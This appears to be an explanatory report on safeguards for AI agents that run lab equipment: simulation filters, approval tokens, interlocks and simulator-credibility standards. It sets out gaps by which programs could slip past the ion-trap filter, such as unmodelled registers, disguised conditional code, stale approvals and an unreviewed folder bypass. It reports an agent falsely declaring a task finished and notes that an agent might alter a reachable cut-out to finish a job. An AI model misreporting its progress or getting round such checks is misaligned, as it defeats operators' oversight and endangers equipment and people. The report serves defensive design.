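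1. A person states a goal, such as cooling the ions. The agent writes a program and submits it as a tool call to a filter, its only intended connection to the equipment.
2. The filter scans the program's text for forbidden constructs, such as commands to the computer's operating system.
3. It runs the program on a separate computer in dax.sim, a simulator that replaces the devices with software models and records every operation the program would carry out.
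4. It compares each frequency, voltage and pulse with the limits that the operator has set for that device. One value outside them blocks the program.
5. If every value passes, the filter issues a token, a permit that works once and only for a call with exactly those contents. If the agent edits the program afterwards, the token is useless.
6. The filter forwards the call, the hardware runs the program, and the agent receives the data.

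A person issues the tokens for riskier actions, such as switching off the radio-frequency field that holds the ions, because all the ions would then be lost. These tokens can be reusable, and the operator can revoke them. Using an instrument that the simulator doesn't cover also requires a token from a person. The filter rejects any program that operates the valve admitting oxygen to the vacuum chamber, and the agent has no interface to the oven that supplies the atoms.

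The filter guarantees that no program it approves will push a listed device past the limits the operator has set for it. Wang and colleagues attacked the system with 1,932 scripts, some of them written by a language model. The filter rejected every straightforward attempt to exceed a limit, including loops that built up a large value in small steps. It also approved all 631 scripts in a set of ordinary calibration programs. No language model takes part in the decision, so an agent can't get past a limit by persuasion.

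The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the filter treats devices that the operator hasn't listed. It says in its description of the filter that the filter blocks a program using such a device and sends it to a person, but in its table of the filter's boundaries that unlisted channels pass. A laboratory that adopts the system should test this case before connecting anything dangerous.

### What the token assumes about the simulator

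The record of operations is only as accurate as the simulator's models of the devices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that dax.sim does not yet reproduce every advanced feature, so a program can write to a low-level register whose physical effect is missing from the record. Suppose the heater had a second register that multiplied the target by ten. A simulator that didn't model this register would record a safe 60 degrees while the real controller was set to 600.

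The simulator also follows only one path through each program. Its model of the light detector always returns zero, so if a program raises the laser power only after detecting light, the simulated run never raises it. The text scan rejects obvious programs of this kind, but a disguised one can get through. Checking every path quickly becomes impractical, since 20 measurements with two possible outcomes each produce more than a million paths. The filter's guarantee therefore covers only programs that fix all their operations in advance, as the calibrations in this experiment did.

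Each program gets its own review, so the operator is responsible for checking how programs combine. One program might leave a laser on at a permitted power, and the next might switch on a second laser aimed at the same spot. Each command is within its limit, but the combined power may be too high. The operator can set a limit on the combined power, but only if they anticipate the problem.

To save time, the filter doesn't simulate a program again if an identical one has already passed, so an approval stays in force even after the limits change. If the operator lowers the heater's limit from 80 degrees to 60, an approved program that sets 70 will still run until the operator deletes the approval by hand. Including the current limits in the record that identifies an approved program would remove this risk, but would require more simulation after each change. The control software can also bypass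 the filter when it scans its folder of experiments, by running a file that the agent has written but nobody has reviewed. Wang and colleagues left this gap open to keep the agent efficient and plan to close it.

None of these checks shows whether an experiment makes sense. While trying to cancel magnetic noise from the power line, the agent repeatedly declared that it had finished when its method had only stopped improving, and an operator had to suggest a different approach. The model answered correctly when asked about the same technical problems in a separate conversation. The limits protected the trap, but supervision showed that the agent could not yet be trusted to decide when the job was done.

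### Checks on each setting at particle accelerators

The Osprey framework (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) checks individual commands as well as programs. It underlies an assistant in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron at Berkeley. Osprey's *Architecture Overview* follows a request to raise the current in a steering magnet by 0.5 amperes. The agent looks up the magnet's channel, reads a current of 1.2 amperes and asks to set it to 1.7. The command must then pass three checks.

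1. A master switch must allow writes.
2. The new value must lie between the channel's minimum and maximum, the change must not exceed the permitted step, and the channel must accept writes.
3. The operator sees the exact value and channel name, and approves or rejects the command.

One of two interchangeable connectors then sends the command either to the accelerator's control system or to a mock.

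The second and third checks catch different mistakes. A limit catches 170 amperes entered instead of 1.7 even if the operator is tired, but it can't catch 1.7 amperes sent to the wrong magnet if that value is permitted there too. The operator can catch that mistake, but only by noticing that a name such as SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT refers to the wrong magnet. A plain description of the magnet, taken from the facility's database rather than from the agent, would make that easier.

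A facility can weaken the third check through its settings. Approval can be always required, skipped, or "selective", where Claude decides whether to ask. A model that has misjudged how risky a command is may also misjudge whether a person needs to see it. The drone software described earlier had a similar problem, because it gave its confirmation code to the model that was asking for permission. In an older version of Osprey, a language model also interprets the operator's reply, so "looks good" counts as approval. Whether "looks good, except for sector 3" counts then depends on how the model interprets it. A simple approve button would avoid this problem.

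The master switch also covers programs that the agent writes, but the limit check in the second step applies only to single writes. According to the older tutorial, programs that use Osprey's own write function still get a limit check, and a scan looks for code that tries to reach the control system some other way. This scan, like the text scan in the ion experiment, can recognize only the patterns its developers have included.

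### A chemistry instrument in Toronto

A University of Toronto study records in detail what such checks do in practice. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose measurements on an instrument that separates the substances in a sample and identifies them by mass. They wanted to find which oxidant, and how much of it, produced the most of an organic dye. Chemists prepared 28 wells by hand, covering six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls.

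The researcher had to give permission twice. One approval fixed the campaign's goal, method, sample volume, permitted wells and maximum number of injections (each injection measures one sample). The other was a separate switch that let the agent act. The agent could then submit measurements without asking the researcher, but software on two computers checked every request. The software refused or deferred 12 requests among the agent's 465 tool calls.

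| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet allowed the agent to act | 1 | Agent's server |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent's server |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Agent's server |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent's server |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Instrument's computer |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Instrument's computer |

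Only 12 of the 465 tool calls (2.6 percent) were refused, but most calls did not ask the instrument to do anything. Ten of the refusals concerned requests to measure a well, and the agent submitted only 31 injections successfully, so refusals were common among requests to use the instrument. Most refusals prevented confusion or waste, such as measuring the same well twice. The agent never requested an unapproved method or went over its budget, so the campaign did not test the checks for either.

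The refusals also all came in the first 52 minutes. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. For at least seven and a half of those hours, there were no refusals. The campaign therefore shows that the agent could work alone overnight when no check stopped it, but not what would have happened if one had stopped it while the researcher was away.

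The approval step did not cover amendments. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign's record, bypassing the approval step. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. But a limit is not secure if the record that holds it can be edited without approval. Amendments are bound to happen in real work, and a system with no proper way to make them encourages people to work around the approval step.

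Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, and Liu and colleagues list it as untested. It refuses new submissions and stops the software from waking the agent when results arrive, but that alone doesn't interrupt a measurement already under way. With this instrument, the likely harm is one lost sample, but a robot arm that kept moving could seriously injure someone's hand.

The agent obtained usable data from 26 wells, flagged the other two as probable failed sample transfers, and found that potassium permanganate worked far better than the other oxidants. Three chemists agreed with its identification of the dye, and the instrument maker's software reproduced the main ranking. The researcher had asked for every well, however, so the campaign could not show whether the agent chose wells sensibly.

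To find that out, Liu and colleagues replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the archived file for each well the agent selected. The agent, its analysis tools and the checks stayed the same. They ran 23 simulated campaigns, varying the number of injections allowed. The agent never found the best well with one or two injections, but it did in two of three campaigns with four injections and in all 14 campaigns with eight or more. Choosing wells at random would succeed 14 percent of the time with four injections and 29 percent with eight.

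The injection limit changed how the agent searched. Under a tight limit, it typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection. In the single campaign that allowed all 28 injections, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at the 21st. If a developer raises the limit when moving from the simulator to the live device, the agent may therefore behave differently than it did in testing.

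This reverses the usual order, since the live run came first and supplied the data for the stand-in. The live run tested control of the instrument and the replay tested the choice of wells, but neither tested both together. The replay also covered only one plate and one model, Claude Opus 5. Random choice is a weak baseline, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because an ordinary optimization program could use the plate's regular layout too.

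### The switch between mock and machine

Every stage depends on knowing where commands go, and a single setting often decides that. In Osprey, the word `mock` or `epics` in a configuration file selects the connector. This is explicit switching, meaning that the connector changes only when a person changes it. The main danger is that someone is wrong about the current setting. They may have left it on live after a demonstration, or started the program with the wrong configuration file. Osprey also has a separate master switch for writes, so a person must make two mistakes before a practice command can move a magnet.

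An explicit switch can also leave part of the system simulated. In Osprey's menu, the operator chooses separately whether to switch the archive of past readings. If the operator declines, the agent controls live magnets but reads their history from a program that generates fake, smooth curves. An agent looking for the cause of a lost beam could then correct a drift that never occurred.

The agent may also remember mock readings after a switch to live equipment. Osprey's mock starts the steering magnet at about 150 amperes under its naming rule, whereas the live magnet in the earlier example carried 1.2. If the agent read the mock and someone then switched to live equipment without clearing the conversation, the agent could turn a request to add 0.5 amperes into a command for 150.5. The limit check should block that command if the facility has entered the right limit. It is safer to end the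 session at the switch and have the agent read every value again.

With automatic switching, the program uses the real device if it responds and the mock if it doesn't. This is convenient on a laptop that moves between an office and a laboratory, but the program can switch when nobody intends it to. Plugging in the heater turns a mock run into a live one. If the cable later comes loose, the mock takes over and reports that it has switched the heater off, while the real block stays at 60 degrees. A program that controls hardware should treat a missing device as an error and never silently replace it with a mock.

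Physically separate switching uses something software can't change, such as a cable or a key. RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)* describes a robot with a key switch that selects set-up or automatic mode. Only authorized people can turn it, it locks in either position, and every change triggers an emergency stop. A laboratory could use the same kind of switch to select mock or live operation, so that the equipment is always stopped when the agent takes control.

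Separate computers offer some of the same protection. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), the agent runs on one computer and the instrument drivers run on another. Each request is checked against fixed rules, and the agent's software saves accepted requests as files in a folder that the second computer monitors. The agent may read the control code, but a person must approve any change to it. A mock could monitor a different folder on a machine with no connection to the instrument, so no setting on the agent's side could turn a practice run into a live one.

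Separation is slower because someone has to walk over and turn the key, which discourages quick comparisons between the mock and the device. The delay is worth it for a robot arm that can injure someone, but an explicit setting and a separate write switch are probably enough for a heater with a good thermal cut-out.

### Faults on live equipment, and interlocks

The refusals in the Toronto checks depended on what the agent happened to request. A developer learns more by causing faults on purpose, as Carnegie Mellon University did with live equipment under the Model Hardware Standard. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* describes how an agent coordinated a pipetting robot, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras through three computers with incompatible interfaces. According to noze's summary of the university's account, the researchers created six faults: a missing plate,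 a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an already active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

This is better evidence than a test with a mock, because the system had to detect each fault through real cameras and devices. But the test covered only six faults. Even if they had been a random sample of the faults a laboratory might meet, the system could be missing up to 39 percent of such faults. All six also seem to have been present before the run began. A plate that slips while the arm is carrying it is harder to handle, because stopping the arm may drop the plate. And blocking a run because the emergency stop is already on doesn't show that the button will stop a moving arm.

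Checks like these run in software, so they can fail along with the software they protect. An interlock in the equipment doesn't depend on that software. For the heater, it could be a thermal switch fixed to the block that cuts the current at 90 degrees, regardless of what the controller has stored. The switch doesn't need a network, a configuration file or a correct reading from the main sensor.

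Suppose the software lets the block overheat once in 1,000 runs, and the thermal switch fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the two failures are independent, both happen together once in a million runs. If the cut-out is instead a program on the same computer, and one in ten of the software failures is caused by the computer freezing, which also disables the cut-out, the block overheats without protection about once in 10,000 runs, a hundred times as often.

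Independence from the agent also matters because a persistent agent, unlike a frozen computer, looks for ways around an obstacle. If the cut-out is a setting or file that the agent can reach, the agent might change it to finish the job, without intending harm. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will cover safety functions that themselves use AI, The Next Web reports.

An interlock may not stop motion immediately. Agilent's *Emergency stops* describes a plate-handling robot with an interlock circuit and recommends a main button that stops every device on that circuit at once. It warns that momentum may still carry the arm to the end of its travel, so people need to stay clear even when someone is ready to press the button. Cutting the power can also be unsafe. It would let the heater cool, but a magnetic gripper would drop whatever it was holding, and the ion trap would lose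 its ions. The designer has to decide which state is safe for each device.

The developer should also test the interlocks, preferably before the agent's first live write. With the block empty and someone ready to unplug the heater, the developer can drive it slowly past 90 degrees and confirm with a separate thermometer that the current stops. The developer should then repeat the test with the agent's computer switched off.

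## How much simulated evidence counts in safety-critical industries

A laboratory can decide for itself when an agent has practised enough on a simulated heater. Companies that make driverless cars, aircraft software, insulin pumps or chemical plants also have to satisfy a regulator or a recognized standard. All four industries accept simulated evidence for some purposes but not all.

| Field | What simulation can replace | What still needs the real thing | What makes the simulator credible |
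|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles in the EU | Many of the manufacturer's driving tests | Track and road tests that the authority conducts or witnesses | A documented assessment, which the authority reviews |
| Aircraft software | Some tests on the aircraft's computer | Selected tests on that computer | An analysis of how the substitute differs from it |
| Artificial-pancreas controllers | Animal trials | Trials in people | Comparison with data from people |
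| Safety systems in process plants | Early tests of the control software | Tests of the installed system before hazardous material arrives | Mostly whatever the owner and supplier agree |

### Driverless vehicles

In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles on fixed routes and cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it to add detailed requirements for automated parking but did not change the rules on simulators.

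Manufacturers can submit simulated results, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, except any that don't apply to the vehicle's intended use. On a test track, the vehicle must stay in its lane for at least five minutes. It must avoid a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 kilometres an hour and a dummy cyclist crossing at 15, and it must not brake hard for a manhole lid. Tests on public roads cover junctions, roundabouts and roadworks.

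The authority chooses the combinations of speed, road curvature and other values, so a manufacturer can't tune the vehicle to a known test. But the authority can try only a few combinations physically. If a scenario has five variables and each can take ten values, there are 100,000 combinations, and testing 20 a day on a track would take almost 14 years. Simulation can cover many more, while the physical tests check a sample.

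After approval, manufacturers must still report serious crashes without delay and show every year that the vehicles' record on the road is consistent with the earlier assessment. A yearly total can show that the assessment was too optimistic, but not which simulated results were wrong.

### Showing that a simulator is credible

The same EU regulation sets out how manufacturers must assess their simulators and record the results in a "simulation handbook". The heater simulator from the first section is simple enough to illustrate the main steps.

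1. **Scope.** The developer states what the simulator is for and what it leaves out. This one predicts the temperature of a bare metal block, so its results don't apply to a block holding a rack of tubes.
2. **Verification.** The developer checks that the program solves its equations correctly. At full power from room temperature, the exact solution is T = 80 − 60 × e^(−t/500), which gives 57.9 degrees after 500 seconds. A simulator that calculates in one-second steps also gives 57.9. With 100-second steps it gives 60.3, so the block would seem to have reached 60 degrees when it was still two degrees short.
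3. **Sensitivity.** The developer changes each value slightly. Raising the heat loss by 10 percent lowers the final temperature from 80 degrees to 74.5. Raising the heat capacity by 10 percent slows the heating but leaves the final temperature at 80, so a developer who cares about the final temperature should measure the heat loss most carefully.
4. **Validation.** The developer compares simulated temperature curves with measured ones, using a tolerance chosen in advance.
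5. **Uncertainty.** Suppose measurements put the heat loss somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2 watts per degree. If the controller sticks at full power, the block could then level off anywhere between 70 and 95 degrees. A sample that decomposes at 90 degrees looks safe at the central estimate of 80, but it isn't safe across the whole range. Limiting the power to 56 watts keeps even the worst case at 90.

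Manufacturers must also store every simulator version they used to produce evidence for approval, trace each result to the version that produced it, and be able to repeat a randomized run exactly. They have to document the training of the people who validate and use the simulator, because someone who doesn't know its limits can misread a correct result.

The regulation sets no numerical tolerance for the difference between simulated and real results. The manufacturer proposes and justifies one. The authority then reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests. A lenient manufacturer could choose a tolerance that its simulator already meets. But a universal number would be hard to set, because a tolerance for braking distance can't be applied to a camera's view through fog.

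The scenarios used for validation must be sufficient to ensure that the simulator performs the same way in other scenarios. This requirement is probably impossible to meet in full, because no finite set of comparisons can guarantee that. For example, comparisons recorded in rooms without reflective glass would not have revealed that the robot would walk towards a table's reflection.

### The new UN rules

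The UN's vehicle forum has also produced rules for automated driving, which require manufacturers to ensure that virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, June 2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country decides whether to put into its own law. The United States belongs to the treaty behind it, but the regulation does not automatically change US law, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

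The other version, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object before then.

Both versions centre on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. They rely more on this argument, company safety management and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in *Information on the amendments introduced*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A safety case can address a hazard that no standard test includes. But its quality depends on an assessor noticing what the manufacturer left out, and two assessors may disagree where a fixed test would produce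 the same result.

The rules also leave the required fidelity open. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London reads the draft as requiring quality in proportion to risk and an explanation of any differences between simulated and real results. He suggests that it sets no accuracy threshold because accuracy depends heavily on how a simulator is configured. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and would gain if manufacturers decided they needed better ones.

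A European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would interpret Regulation No. 185 as allowing virtual tests even when an assessor is confirming the manufacturer's claims, provided the tests stay within the simulator's scope. If the assessor used the manufacturer's simulator, an error in it could affect both the claim and the check. An independently built simulator or a few physical tests would avoid that.

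### Aircraft software and spacecraft

US and European aviation authorities recognize DO-178C, a 2011 standard for aircraft software. It lets developers run some tests on an emulator or an ordinary computer if they analyze how the substitute differs from the target computer, the one that will fly, and which errors it could hide. Selected tests must still run on the target computer with the software integrated into it. Some errors appear only there, such as a calculation that finishes too late or two devices competing for the same data connection.

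The amount of evidence required depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. Software has to meet 71 objectives if its failure could cause a catastrophe, and 26 if its failure would have only a minor effect. Both sets include showing that the program is compatible with the target computer.

DO-178C mainly concerns whether software meets its requirements, while NASA-STD-7009, last revised in 2024, concerns whether people can trust the predictions of a model or simulation. NASA developed the standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that flight, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of insulating foam that had hit the wing. They had calibrated it on fragments hundreds of times smaller. According to the accident board, Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted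 the result because the program usually overestimated damage.

Crater's code may have worked correctly, but the engineers had no evidence about how it behaved for such a large object, so they had no good reason to assume that its usual bias still applied. NASA's standard therefore covers a simulation's input data, validation, uncertainty and history of use as well as its code. An agent developer could make the same mistake by testing the heater simulator between 20 and 80 degrees and then trusting its prediction for 300 degrees.

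### Claude's routes on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes that Claude had planned, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), published by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so the operators could not have stopped the rover in time if a route had been wrong.

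Claude used orbital images and slope data to build a path from ten-metre segments. It critiqued and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers ran the commands through a digital twin of the rover before sending them.

The two published accounts describe that check differently. JPL's team verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the kinds of values a rover reports to Earth, to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. In Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the same number refers to modelling the rover's projected positions and predicting hazards along the route. The twin may well cover both the software interface and the terrain and physics involved in those hazards, but the number of variables doesn't show how accurate it is for either.

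People also reviewed the routes and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Camera images from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. Sand is a serious hazard on Mars, where the rover Spirit got stuck in it in 2009 and never got out. A simulation that took its terrain only from the orbital images would have lacked the same detail Claude did, so the reviewers' access to the ground images mattered as much as their judgement.

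The engineers use the simulation every day, so they can regularly compare its predictions with real drives. Perseverance can also steer around obstacles between waypoints by itself. The successful drives are therefore evidence for the combined system of planner, simulation, reviewers and onboard navigation, and reveal little about how often Claude's plans would succeed without the other parts. Even for the combined system, two successes in two attempts are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 78 percent.

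### Simulated patients

An artificial pancreas reads a person's blood sugar from a sensor and adjusts an insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, so developers used to test their control programs on animals before trying them on people. In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for those animal trials.

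The simulator represents each patient as a set of equations for how meals and insulin change blood sugar. The control program receives a simulated sensor reading and orders a dose, and the equations give the next reading. The accepted version had 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. They differed in traits such as insulin sensitivity, so a developer could see whether a program that suited an average patient would endanger an unusual one.

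The FDA still required trials in people. Boris Kovatchev and the simulator's other developers warned in 2009 that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients. They saw simulation as a way to rule out poor designs and test stability in extreme situations.

The FDA accepted the simulator as a replacement for animal trials, not human ones. Animals are themselves stand-ins for people, and a dog's response to insulin is not obviously a better guide to a person's response than equations fitted to human data. An agent developer could make a similar case for replacing a water test with a good simulation of a foaming protein solution. It would be much harder to justify using the simulation in place of a trial on real protein.

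In 2023 the FDA issued final guidance on assessing the credibility of computational models used in medical device submissions. It covers models based on physical or biological mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models. The developer of a drug-dosing agent could therefore use it to assess the equations that simulate the patient, but not the language model that chooses the doses.

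### Simulated plants

Engineers who build a chemical plant usually test its control software on a simulated plant before start-up, often in a hardware-in-the-loop test with the plant's real controller. This lets operators rehearse an emergency shutdown, and lets engineers correct a sequence that opens two valves in the wrong order, while the pipes are still empty.

Tests on the real equipment follow in stages. A factory acceptance test at the supplier's premises checks the control system before delivery. On site, engineers check that each sensor and valve is connected to the right terminal. Simulation can't establish this because the wiring didn't exist when the simulation ran. Engineers often run water through the plant before introducing the real chemicals.

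In the process industries, IEC 61511 (second edition, 2016) covers safety instrumented systems, interlocks built from sensors, logic and valves that bring a plant to a safe state. Engineers have to validate the installed system by inspection and testing before hazards are present. Testing on a simulated plant can shorten that work by removing errors early, but it cannot replace it.

IEC 61511 sets four levels of reliability for safety functions. At the lowest level, a function may fail up to one in ten times that the plant needs it, and at the third, up to one in a thousand. Engineers choose the level based on the harm the function has to prevent and how often they expect to need it. To show that the function meets that level, they need failure data for its parts, a suitable design and regular tests. A simulated plant can show that the logic closes the right valve, but not how often the real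 valve will jam.

The standard also prohibits engineers from claiming that the ordinary control system reduces a risk more than tenfold, unless they build that system to the standard. In a process plant, the same limit would presumably apply to an agent's release gate running on an ordinary computer, however well the gate performed in simulation.

### Consequences and reliance

Under NASA's standard, the FDA's guidance and the EU's vehicle rules, the amount of evidence a simulator needs depends on how much harm a wrong decision could cause and how far that decision relies on the simulation rather than on physical tests or other evidence. The FDA calls this combination "model risk". Under the EU rules, it determines whether a simulation tool needs a full credibility assessment, needs none, or is left to the assessor's judgement.

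Suppose a developer uses the heater simulator for three decisions:

| Decision | If the simulator is wrong | Other evidence | Credibility needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two tool descriptions to use | A few failed runs | Later tests will show the mistake | Very little |
| Whether the agent can heat water overnight | A lost sample | Supervised runs, and a tested thermal switch | Moderate |
| Whether to leave out the thermal switch | A fire | None | More than the simulator is likely to have |

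The program and its equations are the same in all three rows of the table, so credibility, like fidelity, depends on what the simulator is used for. An easier way to meet a high standard may be to rely less on the simulator, by keeping the thermal switch or running more supervised trials. The developer may then not need to improve the simulator at all.

Agreeing on the principle is easier than applying it. In August 2026, a UN sub-group on testing gave up trying to write further guidance on judging criticality for automated driving because none of the options achieved consensus (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). The sub-group left manufacturers with guidelines from 2024. Reliance can also be hard to rate. A developer may describe a simulation as one of several sources of evidence when the others are a few trials that could never have changed the decision.

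These frameworks also don't account for a controller that behaves differently on simulated and real equipment, which is a source of error for agents. A credibility assessment for an agent's simulator should therefore also cover whether the agent behaves the same on both.

### When the model, the prompt or the tools change

When engineers change approved aircraft software under DO-178C or process-plant software under IEC 61511, they first analyse what the change could affect, then repeat the relevant tests. This works because they can trace a requirement to particular lines of code. If they change how a display shows altitude, for example, they can often rule out an effect on the landing gear.

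Nobody can yet do that reliably for a language model. A new version may make every decision differently, and a sentence added to the prompt to make the agent more careful with acids could also make it slower to report a fault. The developer can still divide the evidence by what has changed.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New language model or prompt | All tests of the agent's decisions, and the comparison with real runs | Tests of the adapter, the release gate and the simulator |
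| New tool, or new wording in a tool's description | Tests of that tool, and of decisions in all tasks where the agent could choose it | Tests of the other adapters and the simulator |
| New adapter code | Tests of the tool path, then a few complete tasks | Validation of the simulator's physics |
| Corrected simulator | Its validation, and every simulated result that supports the release | Real trials and adapter tests |
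| New device firmware | Comparison of the mock with the device, and paired trials | Range checks in the adapter, if the limits are unchanged |

To use such a table, a developer has to know exactly what is running. The EU vehicle regulation has manufacturers define an identifier for the software that matters to the approval. An agent's identifier would have to cover the model version, prompt, tool descriptions, adapter and settings. If a supplier can update the model without changing its name, the developer may be relying on tests of a model that is no longer in use.

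Physical tests take much longer to repeat than simulated ones. Twenty paired trials at 40 minutes each occupy the real heater for more than 13 hours. A developer who changes the prompt every week would lose more than a working day of machine time to each round of trials, and would be tempted to skip them. It is better to group changes into occasional releases and keep using the tested version in between.

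Regulators have begun to look for alternatives to full reapproval. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can describe planned changes in advance, with the tests and acceptance criteria for each. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. A laboratory could similarly write a rule, before a new model arrives, that the model may replace the old one only if it passes the same 300 simulated runs and 20 paired trials. Setting the criteria in advance keeps the developer from choosing them to fit the results.

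In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that vehicle authorities instead regulate a company's processes for data, testing and change control, so that they would not have to reapprove each model update, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would suit software that changes monthly. But a company can follow a sound process and still release a model with an unexpected fault, so for equipment that can injure someone, auditing the process is a weak substitute for testing the new model.

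### Requests nobody can list

EU approval applies to a vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions the manufacturer designed it for, such as a particular business park in daylight without snow. The manufacturer can choose simulated scenarios that cover this domain.

A developer can define the physical part of an agent's domain in much the same way. The heater agent might work only with water-based samples, between 20 and 60 degrees, in one named heater. The release gate can refuse a temperature outside that range. The agent's software could then switch off the heating and call a person, much as a driverless vehicle that can't continue safely brings itself to a stable stop.

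The language part of the domain is much harder to define. Users can phrase a request in many ways, and the agent may also read labels, manuals and error messages that contain misleading instructions. A test with 1,000 phrasings includes only those its author thought of. If the user says "warm the sample" and the agent picks the wrong tube, a gate that checks numbers can't detect the mistake.

The principle that evidence should match consequences and reliance transfers to agents, but it leads to a stricter division of work than in an aircraft or a car. Simulated tests of the model's decisions can support claims about usefulness, such as how often the model finishes a procedure. Claims about preventing serious harm should rest on parts that have few possible inputs and seldom change, such as the thermal switch and the fixed limits in the gate. Developers can test those parts thoroughly, and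 the results remain valid when the model changes. If no such part can block a hazard, such as mixing two individually permitted chemicals, a person has to approve the step or the agent shouldn't have the tool.

### Rules for language-model agents

None of the rules and standards discussed here has requirements specific to language-model agents that operate equipment. Some would apply to such an agent because they depend on what the equipment does. The EU defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task, so a car driven by a language model would need the same approval as any other automated car. In a chemical plant, IEC 61511 would govern the safety system whether an agent or a person chose the settings.

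The EU's AI Act also applies to AI used as a safety component in certain machinery or critical infrastructure. It requires testing and human oversight, but does not specify how closely a simulator must match a machine or how many trials on real hardware must follow. An agent that runs a laboratory heater for research may be covered only by the rules on workplace and product safety.

The UN group on AI in vehicles is still agreeing on definitions and collecting examples of use. It plans to submit a reference document on AI in June 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports.
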